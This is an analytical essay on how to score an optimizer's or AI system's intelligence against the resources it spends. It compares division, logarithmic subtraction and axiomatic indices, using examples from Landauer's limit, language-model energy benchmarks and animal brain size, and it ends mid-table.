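The resources a computation uses can be measured in joules, a physical unit that doesn't depend on anyone's valuation. In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing information requires a minimum amount of energy. *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon* (Bennett, 2011) explains that erasing a memory cell takes two possible states, 0 and 1, to a single state. The basic laws of motion never merge two states into one, so the lost distinction has to pass into the surroundings, usually as heat. The minimum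 is kT ln 2 joules per bit, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature that is about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules, so one joule can erase at most 3.5 × 10^20 bits. Perrier puts the energy that today's transistor circuits actually use at about a billion times the minimum.

These bits measure memory, not optimization. A brute-force search that achieves 40 bits of optimization may erase trillions of bits of memory.

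The limit also applies only to erasure. Bennett notes that a programmer can rewrite any deterministic computation as a series of reversible steps, as long as the new version keeps a copy of the input. The new version need not take much more time or memory, and in principle it could give off almost no heat. For most designs, though, the heat per step approaches zero only as the speed does.

Proesmans, Ehrich and Bechhoefer calculated in *Finite-time Landauer principle* (2020) that the minimum energy for erasing a bit in time t, in units of kT, is between ln 2 + 1/(2t) and ln 2 + 2/t. One unit of t is roughly the time that the particle storing the bit takes to drift across its range. Erasing a bit in 0.01 units requires about 51 kT, and erasing it in 100 units requires about 0.7 kT. If a search uses nearly all its time and energy on erasures, running it at the slower speed gives the same answer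 with about 70 times less energy, but takes 10,000 times as long. The slow run therefore looks more efficient if we count joules but less efficient if we count hours, even though the search is the same.

Real hardware may not offer this saving. *Learning optimal erasure of a Static Random Access Memory* (2024) mentions measurements on working RAM cells in which heat grew in proportion to how long the erasure took.

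### Watts per intelligence

Perrier built a measure of intelligence on Landauer's limit in the 2025 paper. Intelligence, I, is a weighted sum of scores on a fixed list of tasks, each between 0 and 1. If the system uses energy E over a period τ, its watts per intelligence are

Φ = E / (τ × I)

Lower is better, unlike the inverse ratio, intelligence per watt, that Stanford researchers have since measured on language models. The energy is E = F × M × kT ln 2, where M is the number of irreversible operations, such as erasures, and F is how far the hardware exceeds Landauer's minimum. Perrier then assumes that intelligence is at most proportional to irreversible operations, or I ≤ αM for some constant α. Substituting αM for I cancels M and leaves a lower bound:

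Φ ≥ (F × kT ln 2) / (ατ)

If the bound is right, a system can become more efficient only through better hardware (a lower F) or more intelligence per operation (a higher α). Perrier makes the assumption because planning involves imagining several futures and discarding most of them, which erases memory.

Brute force satisfies this assumption, but the bound is then too loose to be of much use. If intelligence is measured in bits of optimization and each trial uses one irreversible operation, α must be at least 1.44, because a single random pick averages 1.44 bits. With α = 1.44, the assumption allows up to 1.44 trillion bits for a trillion trials, but brute force gets 40.7. Its energy per bit is therefore about 35 billion times the bound's minimum.

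The satisfiability problem causes the opposite trouble. Both solvers return the same answers and so have the same intelligence score, but Perrier estimates that the exhaustive search uses 3.6 × 10^18 joules and the solver that knows the pattern uses 3 × 10^−9 joules, excluding the energy used to learn the pattern. If α were just large enough for the exhaustive search, the other solver would score about 2^90 times more than the assumption allows. So α depends on the most efficient system that could exist, and nobody knows how efficient that would be. Reversible programming weakens the assumption further, because a reversible program needs to erase little more than its input and its answer, however long and difficult the computation.

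Perrier acknowledges that it is unclear how far the link between intelligence and irreversible operations holds. The 2026 paper does not use α and calculates the minimum from the operations each system actually performs.

### Charging for space, time and energy together

Özkural starts from the computation instead of a list of tasks, and defines a computation's "volume" as the space it occupies multiplied by the time it occupies that space, in cubic metres times seconds. On a machine whose memory grows by one cell per step, the volume after t steps is 1 + 2 + … + t = t(t+1)/2. Unlike a count of operations, volume takes into account how much memory the machine holds and for how long.

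For energy, Özkural defines the cost of discovery as the energy needed to run the shortest program that fits the data, multiplied by 2 to the power of the program's length in bits. The multiplier is roughly the number of programs that a search starting with the shortest must try before it finds the right one. A related measure adds the program's length to the base-2 logarithm of the energy needed to run it, which is Levin complexity with energy in place of running time.

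Özkural also derives a limit from the physicist Seth Lloyd's estimate that the universe has performed at most about 10^120 operations. Since 10^120 is about 2^399, a search that used all of those operations would not be guaranteed to find a law whose shortest description is longer than about 400 bits. Brute force has nearly the same limit, because 10^120 trials yield about 399 bits of optimization on average.

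Even in physical units, the choice of formula can reverse a ranking. Özkural favours bits per second per joule, a unit from Ray Solomonoff, a founder of the mathematical theory of induction. The table applies this and other measures to the fast and slow runs of the same search, where τ is the length of each run.

| Measure | Better run | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Fast | 10,000 times |
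| Energy | Slow | About 70 times |
| Bits per second per joule | Fast | About 140 times |
| Watts per intelligence | Slow | About 700,000 times |

Taking longer worsens a run's score in Solomonoff's unit but improves it in Perrier's watts per intelligence, because spreading the same energy over more time lowers the power. Perrier's measure is therefore fair only if every system gets the same time τ, so that a slow system finishes fewer tasks and loses points.

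### Fix the exchange rate before seeing the results

Suppose two systems each achieve 40 bits of optimization on the same task, one using an hour and 10 kilowatt-hours and the other using ten hours and 1 kilowatt-hour. If an hour counts the same as a kilowatt-hour, each system uses 11 units of resources and they tie. The first system wins if an hour counts for more, and the second wins if it counts for less, so anyone who sets the exchange rate after seeing these figures can choose the winner.

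Fixing the rate beforehand avoids this, and the rate can come from the opportunity costs of whoever is paying. For a customer who loses $5 for each hour of delay and pays $0.20 per kilowatt-hour, the first system costs $7 and the second $50.20. When nobody has set a rate in advance, the measurer should report each resource separately, next to the bits. Similarly, Takahashi and Hayashi recommend that a report of bits per joule state the boundary, the elapsed time and the average power, and also give bits per second where speed matters.

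Some systems can still be compared using a separate figure for each resource. A system that achieves at least as many bits of optimization as another and uses no more of any resource is at least as good at every exchange rate. If each system uses less of a different resource, the figures alone don't rank them, and Yudkowsky's ordering stays partial.

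## Test plain division: why bits per unit of resource ranks the smallest systems first

For a single resource, Yudkowsky's plain division is the simplest rule. Brute force is a good test case. It averages H_N / ln 2 bits from N trials, or H_N / (N ln 2) bits per trial.

| Trials N | Average bits | Bits per trial |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.44 | 1.44 |
| 2 | 2.16 | 1.08 |
| 32 | 5.86 | 0.18 |
| 1,024 | 10.83 | 0.011 |
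| 2^20 (about a million) | 20.83 | 0.00002 |

All five rows describe the same method, so a measure of intelligence should give them nearly the same score, but division makes the score fall by a factor of about 73,000 from the top row to the bottom. The highest score goes to a single random guess, which involves no search. Searching longer always lowers the ratio, because H_N / N is the average of 1, 1/2, 1/3, ..., 1/N, and each new term is smaller than those before it.

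Even a skillful search can rank below a random guess when bits are divided by resources. Suppose a van has ten stops to make, and the outcomes are the 3,628,800 possible orders, ranked from shortest to longest. The shortest scores 21.8 bits. Dynamic programming, a standard exact method, finds it by working out the best way to cover each subset of the stops, which takes about 23,000 additions. If a trial means adding up one complete route, which takes 9 additions, the method uses as much computation as 2,560 trials. Exhaustive search uses about 1,400 times as much. But dynamic programming scores only 0.0085 bits per trial, while a driver who picks one order at random averages 1.44. To outrank the driver, a program would have to find the shortest route with no more computation than it takes to add up 15 routes.

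### Why the smallest budget wins

Let B(R) be the bits that a system achieves with a budget of R, and suppose each extra unit of resource adds no more than the one before. The curve of B against R then bends downward, and a straight line between any two of its points lies on or below it. Draw the line from the point at zero budget to the point at R. At any smaller budget r,

B(r) ≥ (r/R) × B(R) + (1 − r/R) × B(0)

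Dividing both sides by r gives

B(r)/r ≥ B(R)/R + (1/r − 1/R) × B(0)

B(0) is the score when no resources are used. It can't be negative, so the smaller budget always has a ratio at least as high as the larger one. If B(0) is above zero, the last term grows without limit as r shrinks, and so does the ratio. B(0) usually is above zero, because some outcome occurs even if the system does nothing. When the default distribution correctly describes that outcome, the average score is 1.44 bits, so a computer that is switched off has an infinite ratio because it uses no resources.

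The proof covers one system at different budgets. A second system with a larger budget can still match or beat its score, but only if its bits are higher by at least the same factor. To match a 10-bit system while using 100 times the resources, it has to reach 1,000 bits, which means hitting a target that covers one part in 2^1000 of the space.

One commenter on Yudkowsky's definition complained that a person who receives more money than he can use well does not become stupider. Another replied that the rule counts the resources the task needs rather than all the agent owns, so somebody who can solve a problem for $5 can still solve it for $5 after receiving a million. The summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization* likewise divides by "the resources needed". This answers the complaint for tasks that are either finished or unfinished, but not for tasks where extra money buys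 a slightly better result, as in a contest with rivals, because the agent then spends more and the ratio falls.

### A thermostat and a phone

Suppose a room without a thermostat would be equally likely to settle at any temperature between 0 and 32 °C. A thermostat that keeps it within one degree of 20 °C confines it to 2 of those 32 degrees, which counts as 4 bits. If the device draws a hundredth of a watt, it uses 36 joules in an hour. An engineer's brain, at 20 watts, uses 576,000 joules in an eight-hour day, so the engineer would have to achieve 64,000 bits to match the thermostat's bits per joule. Older thermostats use a metal strip that bends as the room warms and opens a switch. They need no power supply, so their bits per joule have no upper limit.

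Someone could object that the thermostat achieves nothing without the heater. If we count a one-kilowatt heater as part of the system, the hour uses 3.6 million joules, and the engineer needs only 0.64 bits in a day to match the system's bits per joule, which is less than a random pick achieves on average. Both results are absurd, and they differ by a factor of 100,000 only because we drew the system's boundary in a different place.

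Another commenter on Yudkowsky's proposal compared a supercomputer AI that thinks at a third-grade level with a phone AI that thinks at a second-grade level on a thousandth of the resources. The commenter argued that people would still call the supercomputer AI more intelligent, because in ordinary English "intelligent" refers to power, not efficiency.

The example doesn't include bit counts, so suppose the phone achieves 20 bits and the supercomputer 25. The phone's ratio is then 800 times higher. This order may be right, since brute force gains about ten bits from a thousand times the trials and the supercomputer gained only five. But if the supercomputer had reached 60 bits, a much larger gain than brute force would give, the phone's ratio would still be 333 times higher. The supercomputer would need 20,000 bits to match it. The commenter's argument depends on how well the phone's program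 would do on the supercomputer, which division leaves out. If that program reached fifth-grade level there, most people would call it the better one.

### When division is the right rule

Engineers can divide a heat engine's work by its fuel without this problem, because twice the fuel gives about twice the work. The same holds for a system that solves many independent problems, each using its own fixed amount of resources. The chance that random picks match every result is the product of the separate chances, so the bits add up. Twice as many problems therefore give twice the bits for twice the resources, and the ratio stays the same.

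A thousand combination locks with 1,024 settings each and a single lock with 2^10,000 settings both count as 10,000 bits. Trying settings one by one opens the thousand locks in about half a million trials on average, but in practice would never finish on the single lock. Bits per trial is a sensible way to compare lock-pickers on the small locks. It also removes the inflation from repetition, since opening two thousand of them takes about a million trials, which doubles the bits but leaves the ratio the same.

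The rule works for the locks because a lock is either open or shut, so every picker does each job equally well. If the quality of solutions can vary from problem to problem, the bias returns on every problem. A dispatcher who picks a random route for each of a thousand vans still scores 1.44 bits per trial, far more than one who finds the shortest route every time.

### Accuracy per watt

*Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) applies a ratio of this kind to language models, to find out whether small models on people's own machines could take over work from data centres. It divides a model's average accuracy by the average power, in watts, that the chip draws while the model answers. The paper also reports accuracy per joule, which divides accuracy by the energy each answer takes.

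The study covers more than 20 models and eight chips, from Apple's M4 Max desktop chip to Nvidia's B200 for data centres. The million or so questions are mostly real ChatGPT prompts and reasoning problems, in equal numbers, plus two smaller sets of exam questions. For the chat prompts, a language model compared each answer with one from Qwen3-235B, a large model. The other sets came with reference answers. The chips handled one question at a time. In their summary of the project, Saad-Falcon and colleagues call accuracy "an imperfect proxy" for capability.

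Accuracy is not a count of bits, but dividing it by power also favors the smallest systems. MMLU-Pro, one of the exam sets, offers ten choices per question, so random guessing gets about 10% right. A chip that guesses at random on a hundredth of a watt scores 0.1 / 0.01 = 10 per watt, about 5,000 times the figure for Qwen3-32B on the M4 Max.

This problem doesn't affect the study's main result, that accuracy per watt rose 5.3 times between the best local pairing of model and chip in 2023 and the best in 2025. The newer pairing answered 71.3% of questions correctly, up from 23.2%, and the ratios imply that it also drew less power, so it would rank higher under any sensible rule for combining accuracy and power.

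Within one family of models, the effect of size depends on the unit. These are the figures for Qwen3 models on the B200:

| Model (billions of parameters) | Accuracy | Accuracy per watt (× 10⁻³) | Accuracy per joule (× 10⁻⁵) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 49.3% | 1.95 | Not reported |
| 8 | 57.5% | 2.27 | 8.71 |
| 14 | 59.5% | 2.35 | Not reported |
| 32 | 69.5% | 2.75 | 5.91 |

Dividing the accuracy column by the accuracy-per-watt column gives about 253 watts in every row, so the chip draws the same power whichever of the four models it runs. A bigger model keeps it running for longer. On a single chip, then, accuracy per watt is accuracy divided by a constant. It rises with model size because it leaves out the extra energy bigger models use, so the rise isn't evidence against a bias toward small systems. Accuracy per joule includes that energy, and it falls by about a third from the 8-billion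 to the 32-billion model. The M4 Max shows the same decline, but there it is smaller than the spread between measurement runs.

The bias is clearest in tests that Saad-Falcon and colleagues ran on an iPhone 16 Pro. They used several small models, some at reduced precision, which means storing the model's numbers in fewer bits to save memory and energy.

| Model on the phone | Precision | Accuracy | Accuracy per joule (× 10⁻⁵) |
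|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 16-bit | 42.5% | 38.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 8-bit | 40.5% | 66.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4-bit | 38.0% | 108.7 |
| Gemma3-4B | 4-bit | 32.0% | 108.5 |
| Granite-4.0-h-tiny | 4-bit | 28.5% | 114.7 |

The last three scores are too close to rank, given the variation between runs. Even so, the model that got the fewest questions right scored three times as high as the one that got the most right.

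The phone also beats the M4 Max in accuracy per watt on the same 4-bit Qwen3 model, scoring 38.0% at 9.5 watts against 44.5% at 240 watts. The study reports that the phone's accuracy per watt is about seven times the M4 Max's, but the study's accuracy and power figures give a ratio of about 22. The phone's accuracy per joule is only about twice as high, because the phone takes 36.8 seconds per question and the M4 Max takes 3.5.

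The study also includes a small test on GAIA, a set of 165 assistant tasks that require tools. On a server with eight data-centre chips, MiniMax-M2.5 solved 16.4% of the tasks and Qwen3-30B solved 8.6%. The two tied on accuracy per watt, but Qwen3-30B's accuracy per joule was almost four times as high. Since Qwen3-30B solved only about half as many tasks, it is hardly four times as useful to someone who needs them done.

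Unlike these ratios, a separate simulation compares small and large systems at equal accuracy. It sends each question to a smaller local model if one can answer it, and otherwise to Qwen3-235B in a data centre, so the quality of the answers matches the large model's. For the reasoning questions, local models of up to 4 billion parameters saved 46.3% of the energy that the large model alone would use. Allowing local models of up to 120 billion parameters raised the saving to 85.9%, because fewer questions had to go to the data centre. Adding larger local models therefore saved energy at fixed quality, even though accuracy per joule tends to favour smaller ones.

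Perrier's watts per intelligence has the same weakness, because a device that uses almost no energy and scores slightly above zero gets close to the best possible figure. This doesn't distort Perrier's comparison of three chips, since they all run the same network and differ only in energy use.

### Brains and bodies

Biologists have faced a similar problem for decades in comparing the intelligence of animals. A bigger animal needs a bigger brain to run its body, so brain mass alone seems an unfair measure, and the obvious correction is to divide it by body mass. The table uses rounded, typical masses.

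| Animal | Body | Brain | Brain ÷ body | Encephalization quotient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Etruscan shrew | 2 g | 0.06 g | 3.0% | 0.3 |
| Capuchin monkey | 3 kg | 70 g | 2.3% | 2.8 |
| Human | 65 kg | 1,350 g | 2.1% | 7.0 |
| Gorilla | 120 kg | 500 g | 0.4% | 1.7 |
| African elephant | 5,000 kg | 5,000 g | 0.1% | 1.4 |

Dividing brain mass by body mass ranks the shrew, one of the smallest mammals, above humans. Across mammals, brain mass grows roughly as body mass to the power 2/3, so the ratio of brain to body mass shrinks as body mass to the power −1/3. On average, a mammal a thousand times heavier than another has a tenth of its ratio.

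The psychologist Harry Jerison dealt with this in *Evolution of the Brain and Intelligence* (1973) by comparing each animal with the brain expected at its size. His encephalization quotient is

EQ = E / (0.12 × P^(2/3))

where E is brain mass and P is body mass, both in grams. The bottom of the fraction is a curve fitted to living mammals, so an EQ of 1 means an average brain for a mammal of that weight. Humans come out at about 7 and the shrew at about 0.3. Taking logarithms turns the quotient into a subtraction, the log of the actual brain mass minus the log of the expected one, much as surplus bits subtract what brute force would achieve.

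The brute-force correction takes its expected value from a proof, but Jerison's takes it from a sample of animals, so it changes with the sample. With an exponent of 2/3, the elephant's quotient is about 4.5 times the shrew's, but later fits to mammals gave an exponent closer to 3/4, and with 3/4 the ratio is only 1.3. A quotient fitted to AI systems would have the same problem, because each new generation of models would move the line and change the scores of the old ones.

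Correcting for size doesn't guarantee a measure of intelligence either. The quotient puts capuchins well above gorillas. Robert Deaner and colleagues reported in 2007 that, among primates other than humans, overall brain size predicted performance on cognitive tests better than the quotient did, so the correction for body size removed some information about cognitive ability.

### Thresholds, overheads and size classes

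The ratio is easy to explain, so some measurers will want to keep it and repair it. One way is to set a minimum level of performance and rank only the systems that reach it, which removes the random guess and the thermostat. Among the remaining systems, though, the ratio still tends to favour the one that reaches the minimum with the fewest resources, and the choice of minimum can decide which system ranks first. With a minimum accuracy of 50%, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model beats the 32-billion one per joule on the B200, but it no longer qualifies when the minimum is 60%.

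A threshold is reasonable when the purpose sets it, as when a lock has to open or a bridge has to carry a known load. The measurer can then ignore any performance beyond the requirement and compare the resources each system uses to meet it. Division does no harm here because the numerator is the same for every system.

Another repair adds a fixed overhead c to the resources spent, so that the score becomes B / (R + c) and no longer shoots up as R goes to zero. For brute force with an overhead of 1,000 trials, a single guess scores 0.0014, and the best score, 0.0071, goes to a search of about 200 trials. With an overhead of a million trials, the best search has about 91,000 trials. Brute force is the same method at every search length, so the overhead has only moved the favoured length from one guess to a number that depends on c.

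Leaving out real overheads, though, is an accounting error. A chip draws power even when it has little to do, and answering many questions at once spreads that power among them. On the B200, Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B used 6,449 joules per question when answering one at a time and 548 when answering 64 together. GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model that uses only a small part of its parameters for each word, gained even more from answering questions together.

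| Model on the B200 | Accuracy per joule, one question at a time (× 10⁻⁵) | Accuracy per joule, 64 at once (× 10⁻⁵) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8.92 | 104.93 |
| Qwen3-14B | 7.22 | 80.61 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6.72 | 132.21 |

Saad-Falcon and colleagues write that the rankings stay stable as the number of simultaneous questions changes, but in these figures the largest model moves from last place to first. The small models led partly because the chip was tested at a load far below its capacity. A measurer who includes an overhead should therefore measure it under realistic use rather than pick a value of c because the resulting ranking looks right.

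The last fix is to compare systems only within a size class, as boxing does. Another commenter on Yudkowsky's proposal noted that IQ tests already work roughly this way, since everyone gets the same time and nobody can use a calculator. If the budgets are exactly equal, dividing by them doesn't change the ranking, and the system with more bits ranks higher. But if budgets vary within a class, division still favors smaller systems. In a class of 1,024 to 2,048 trials, brute force scores 1.8 times as high with 1,024 trials as with 2,048. Narrower classes reduce this bias but leave more pairs of systems unranked, including the phone and the supercomputer.

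## Put resources on a logarithmic scale: divide by the logarithm or subtract it

Plain division sets bits, which are already a logarithm, against a raw count of resources, so the denominator soon swamps the numerator. Taking the logarithm of N, the number of trials that the budget would pay for, puts both quantities on one scale. There are then two obvious ways to combine them:

Log quotient = B / log₂ N

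Surplus bits = B − log₂ N

On the ten-stop delivery route, dynamic programming found the best order, worth 21.8 bits, using as much computation as 2,560 trials. The base-2 logarithm of 2,560 is 11.3, so the program's log quotient is 1.93 and its surplus is 10.5 bits. A driver who picks one order at random averages 1.44 bits, all of it surplus because the logarithm of one trial is zero. Dividing by the number of trials ranked the driver above the program, but subtracting the logarithm puts the program nine bits ahead.

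### A multiplier and an exponent

The quantity 2^B equals 1/p, the number of random picks it takes on average to get an equally good result. Dividing it by N compares the trials that brute force would need with the trials that the system's budget would have paid for. Surplus bits are the logarithm of that ratio:

B − log₂ N = log₂(2^B / N)

So subtraction is also a kind of division. To get surplus bits, we divide 2^B by N and then take the logarithm. To get the plain ratio, we take the logarithm of 2^B first and then divide by N. The two rules differ only in the order of these steps, but that order determines whether a random guess ranks first.

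A system with D surplus bits therefore did something for which brute force would need 2^D times the resources. The route program has 10.5 surplus bits, and 2^10.5 is about 1,400, which matches the direct count of how many times more computation exhaustive search uses. Ten surplus bits mean a factor of about a thousand, and twenty mean a factor of about a million.

The log quotient q is the exponent in 2^B = N^q, so a quotient of 2 means that the system did as well as brute force would with N² trials. The quotient suits Grover's algorithm, which achieves about 2 log₂ T + 0.70 bits after T queries. Its quotient is 2.04 at a million queries and 2.02 at a trillion, while its surplus over ordinary trials grows from 20.7 bits to 40.7. The surplus is a better fit for a program that is always a thousand times as efficient as brute force. Such a program has 10 surplus bits at every budget, but its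 quotient falls from 2.0 at 2^10 trials to 1.25 at 2^40.

Brute force itself should score about the same however long it runs:

| Trials N | Average bits | Log quotient | Surplus bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.44 | Undefined | 1.44 |
| 2 | 2.16 | 2.16 | 1.16 |
| 32 | 5.86 | 1.17 | 0.86 |
| 1,024 | 10.83 | 1.08 | 0.83 |
| 2^20 (about a million) | 20.83 | 1.04 | 0.83 |

The surplus drifts by 0.6 bits over the whole range, about a third of the standard deviation of a single run. The quotient also settles down, but it fails when N is small. At one trial, log₂ N is zero and the quotient is undefined. Below one trial, the logarithm is negative, so a system that reaches 10 bits with half the resources of one trial gets a quotient of −10 and ranks last despite its excellent performance.

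Small budgets also make the quotient hard to interpret, because a score that luck could not plausibly produce with a large budget can come from ordinary luck with a small one. With two trials, a quotient of 4 means a 4-bit result, and brute force does at least that well 12% of the time. With a million trials, it means an 80-bit result, which brute force would match about once in 10^18 runs.

Subtraction also has a problem below one trial. As N approaches zero, −log₂ N grows without limit, so a switched-off computer again gets an infinite score, although each halving of resources now adds only one bit. Subtracting log₂(1 + N) instead fixes this by counting the outcome of doing nothing as one draw in addition to the N trials. The switched-off computer then averages 1.44 bits, like any other random pick. At a million trials, this change lowers the score by about a millionth of a bit.

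With that repair, no system's surplus can exceed the bits it achieved. The thermostat that held a room within one degree of 20 °C achieved 4 bits, so its surplus is at most 4, however little power it draws. Under plain division, an engineer needed 64,000 bits in a day to match it. Now the engineer is certain to have a higher surplus after doing something for which brute force would need more than 16 times the engineer's resources.

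### Yudkowsky's two minds

Yudkowsky's counterexample to dividing optimization by resources compares a mind that achieves 40 bits of optimization with a trillion operations to one that achieves 80 bits with two trillion. If each trial takes one operation, the base-2 logarithm of the number of trials is 39.86 for the first mind and 40.86 for the second.

| Measure | 40 bits from 10^12 operations | 80 bits from 2 × 10^12 | Two separate 40-bit problems, 10^12 each |
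|---|---|---|---|
| Bits per trillion operations | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Log quotient | 1.00 | 1.96 | 1.00 on each |
| Surplus bits | 0.14 | 39.14 | 0.27 in total |
| Resource multiplier | 1.1 | 600 billion | 1.1 |

The two minds have the same ratio, but the second mind's quotient is roughly twice the first's. The surplus shows that the first mind did no better than blind search, while brute force would need 600 billion times as many operations as the second mind to match its result. The surplus therefore supports Yudkowsky's guess that the second mind was probably better designed, and it shows a much larger gap between the two than the quotient does.

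The last column shows how easily that conclusion can go wrong. Suppose the second mind's 80 bits came from two combination locks with 2^40 settings each, and that it spent a trillion operations on each lock. Brute force can open the locks one at a time, so it would need about 2^40 tries per lock, or 2.2 trillion altogether, rather than 2^80. The mind used 2 trillion. Each lock gives a surplus of 40 − 39.86 = 0.14 bits, and the two together give 0.27.

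So the rule for several problems is to subtract on each one and then add:

Total surplus = Σ (Bᵢ − log₂ Nᵢ)

Here Bᵢ is the number of bits achieved on problem i, and Nᵢ is the number of trials that the resources spent on it would allow. Adding all the bits first and subtracting a single logarithm at the end gives brute force a high score. For example, a picker who is allowed 1,024 tries on each of a thousand locks with 1,024 settings can open every one without any skill. Subtracting the logarithm for each lock gives 10 − 10 = 0 surplus bits per lock, whereas subtracting the logarithm of the total number of tries from the total bits gives about 10,000 − 20 = 9,980.

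Whether two problems count as separate depends on the checker. If the checker reports only whether both locks are open, brute force has to search pairs of settings, so the task is a single 80-bit problem and the surplus of 39.14 is correct. Many real tasks are only partly separable. A programmer can test some parts of a program separately and others only when everything is in place, so a measurer has to decide which parts brute force could have checked separately.

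Adding scores across problems also adds up small errors in the baseline. With 1,024 random picks per problem, brute force has an average surplus of 0.83 bits. Over a thousand problems, that comes to about 830 bits, enough to look like overwhelming evidence of skill. When there are many problems, the measurer should subtract the exact brute-force average, H_N / ln 2, from each score.

A total also grows with the number of problems, so systems that faced different numbers of them should be compared by average surplus per problem, which is the logarithm of the geometric mean of the multipliers. If a system is level with brute force on one problem and a million times better on another, its average surplus is about 10 bits, a multiplier of about a thousand. But if the system spent equal resources on the two, brute force would need about 500,000 times the system's total budget to solve both. The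 average gives each problem equal weight, while brute force's total budget depends almost entirely on the problem where it does worst.

### When the same answer solves every problem

In the number-naming game from *A universal score for optimizers*, adding scores over problems is misleading. An agent that says 8 in a single round earns 1.74 bits. If each round uses one trial, log₂ N is zero, so adding round by round gives 174 surplus bits after a hundred rounds. Scoring all the rounds together doesn't fix this, because that score also grows with the length of the game.

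The rounds are not independent problems, since solving the first one solves the rest. The measurer should score the choice of 8 once, however many rounds follow.

A comment under the post proposed drawing random programs instead of random moves as a more general fix. A program that always outputs 9 is short, so it has a fixed chance of being drawn regardless of the number of rounds, and it beats the agent every time. That chance caps the agent's score. The fix makes the baseline depend on program length, and therefore on the programming language.

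### Changing the unit

Suppose system X gets 20 bits from 2^10 units of some resource, and system Y gets 36 bits from 2^20 units on the same task. If we count the resource in units 32 times smaller, X's budget becomes 2^15 units and Y's becomes 2^25.

| | X | Y | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log quotient, original units | 20 / 10 = 2.00 | 36 / 20 = 1.80 | X |
| Log quotient, smaller units | 20 / 15 = 1.33 | 36 / 25 = 1.44 | Y |
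| Surplus bits, original units | 20 − 10 = 10 | 36 − 20 = 16 | Y by 6 |
| Surplus bits, smaller units | 20 − 15 = 5 | 36 − 25 = 11 | Y by 6 |

Under division, the change of unit reverses the ranking, although neither system has changed. The two tie when the new unit is about 5.7 times smaller than the old one, so switching from minutes to seconds is enough to change the winner. Under subtraction, a smaller unit adds the same number to the logarithm of every system's resources, so the gap between X and Y stays at 6 bits.

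Even if a trial is the natural unit, as a defender of the quotient can argue, nobody knows exactly how much computation one takes. Smith's Gray code cut the work of trying all the keys of a 56-bit cipher by a factor of about 56, which shifts log₂ N by 5.8. A shift that large would reverse the ranking of X and Y, so a programmer who found a faster way to check candidates could change which system ranks higher without changing either system. Surplus bits also need a unit before a single score means anything, but the choice of unit doesn't affect the order of systems on one task.

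### Jiang's axioms for a logarithmic charge

Jiang (2026), in *CPR-IE*, derived a logarithmic penalty for resources from axioms rather than from a baseline. CPR-IE (Compression–Prediction–Resource Intelligence Efficiency) is an index for comparing systems under one agreed test procedure.

Let T be the resources a system uses, T₀ a reference amount in the same unit, and x = T/T₀. Jiang looks for a function L(x) that gives the burden of those resources, and requires three things of it. More resources must mean more burden. Near zero, the burden must grow at the same rate as x. The remaining axiom concerns expansions in steps. If 1 + x is one expansion factor and 1 + y another, carrying out both gives (1 + x)(1 + y), which is an increase of x + y + xy, and the burdens of the two steps must add up:

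L(x + y + xy) = L(x) + L(y)

For example, expanding by half and then doubling gives 1.5 × 2 = 3, so the burden of tripling must equal the burden of the two steps together. A function that obeys this rule turns multiplication into addition, and the only increasing functions that do so are logarithms. The condition near zero then fixes the natural logarithm, and the result is

L = ln(1 + T/T₀)

The result depends on the axiom about steps. Without it, L(x) = x satisfies the other two conditions, and the burden is proportional to the resources. Jiang concedes that the axiom contains the logarithm "almost by definition", but defends it as a way to state the assumption so that people can test it. The testable prediction is that doubling 1 + x adds ln 2 to the burden from any starting level.

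Someone paying for the resources could reject that prediction, since going from one million dollars to two million hurts more than going from one dollar to two. When the goal is to measure skill, brute-force search justifies the logarithm in a way the axiom does not. Each doubling of trials gives a blind searcher about one more bit of optimization, so subtracting a fixed amount per doubling removes what the extra trials alone would achieve. This argument applies only to search by trial, so it doesn't justify a logarithmic penalty for resources in general.

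Jiang's index has two benefits to set against the burden. Compression, C, is a reference description length divided by the length the system needs, including the description of the system itself. Prediction, P, is exp(−ℓ/τ), where ℓ is the system's average prediction error under an agreed scoring rule and τ sets the scale. Further axioms make the score rise with C and P and fall with the burden, and set it to 1 at a reference point. The most restrictive of them requires that multiplying one quantity by a given factor always change the score in the same proportion, whatever the values of the others. Together these give

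I = C^α P^β / [1 + ln(1 + T/T₀)]^γ

where the exponents α, β and γ are positive numbers that the measurer chooses.

To apply the formula to brute force, suppose optimization is the only benefit, the exponents are 1 and T₀ is the resources used by one trial. If the benefit is B, in bits, the score after N trials is B / [1 + ln(1 + N)]. This is a log quotient in which the added 1s keep the denominator from reaching zero. If the benefit is 2^B, the equivalent number of random tries, the score is 2^B / [1 + ln(1 + N)]. For both scores, the table sets B to the average bits from N trials.

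| Trials N | Benefit in bits | Benefit as 2^B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 1.6 |
| 32 | 1.30 | 13 |
| 1,024 | 1.37 | 230 |
| 2^20 (about a million) | 1.40 | 126,000 |

When the benefit B is measured in bits and divided by the natural logarithm of the number of trials, brute force's score levels off, approaching 1.44. If 2^B replaces B, the score grows almost in proportion to the trials, so the search that uses the most resources scores highest, as it does with raw bits. The plain ratio of bits to resources favors small searches instead, because it leaves the resources off the logarithmic scale. A usable rule has to put both the benefit and the resources on that scale.

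Jiang's axioms do not determine the scale on which a benefit should enter, and this choice matters more than the exponents. The index's prediction term, P, is an exponential of the error, so it is on the same kind of scale as 2^B. P does not grow without limit as the budget grows, because it cannot exceed 1 when the error cannot be negative.

The reference amount T₀ causes the same problem as the unit in the log quotient. Jiang proves that changing the unit of T and T₀ together leaves every score unchanged, but that changing only T₀ can change the ranking. With benefits in bits and T₀ equal to one original unit, X scores 2.52 and Y 2.42. With T₀ 32 times smaller, X scores 1.75 and Y 1.96. Jiang treats a new T₀ as a new test procedure, so a measurer who adopts the index has to fix T₀ before seeing the results.

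The choice of exponents is less likely to mislead. One system dominates another if it does at least as well on compression, prediction and resource use, and strictly better on at least one. Jiang proves that a dominating system scores higher under every choice of positive exponents, so changing the exponents can change the order of two systems only when neither dominates the other. If a system scores higher than one that dominates it, there is an error in the measurements or the code.

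Jiang illustrates this with three imaginary systems, taking T₀ as 1:

| System | C | P | T | Score, all exponents 1 | Score, α = 2 |
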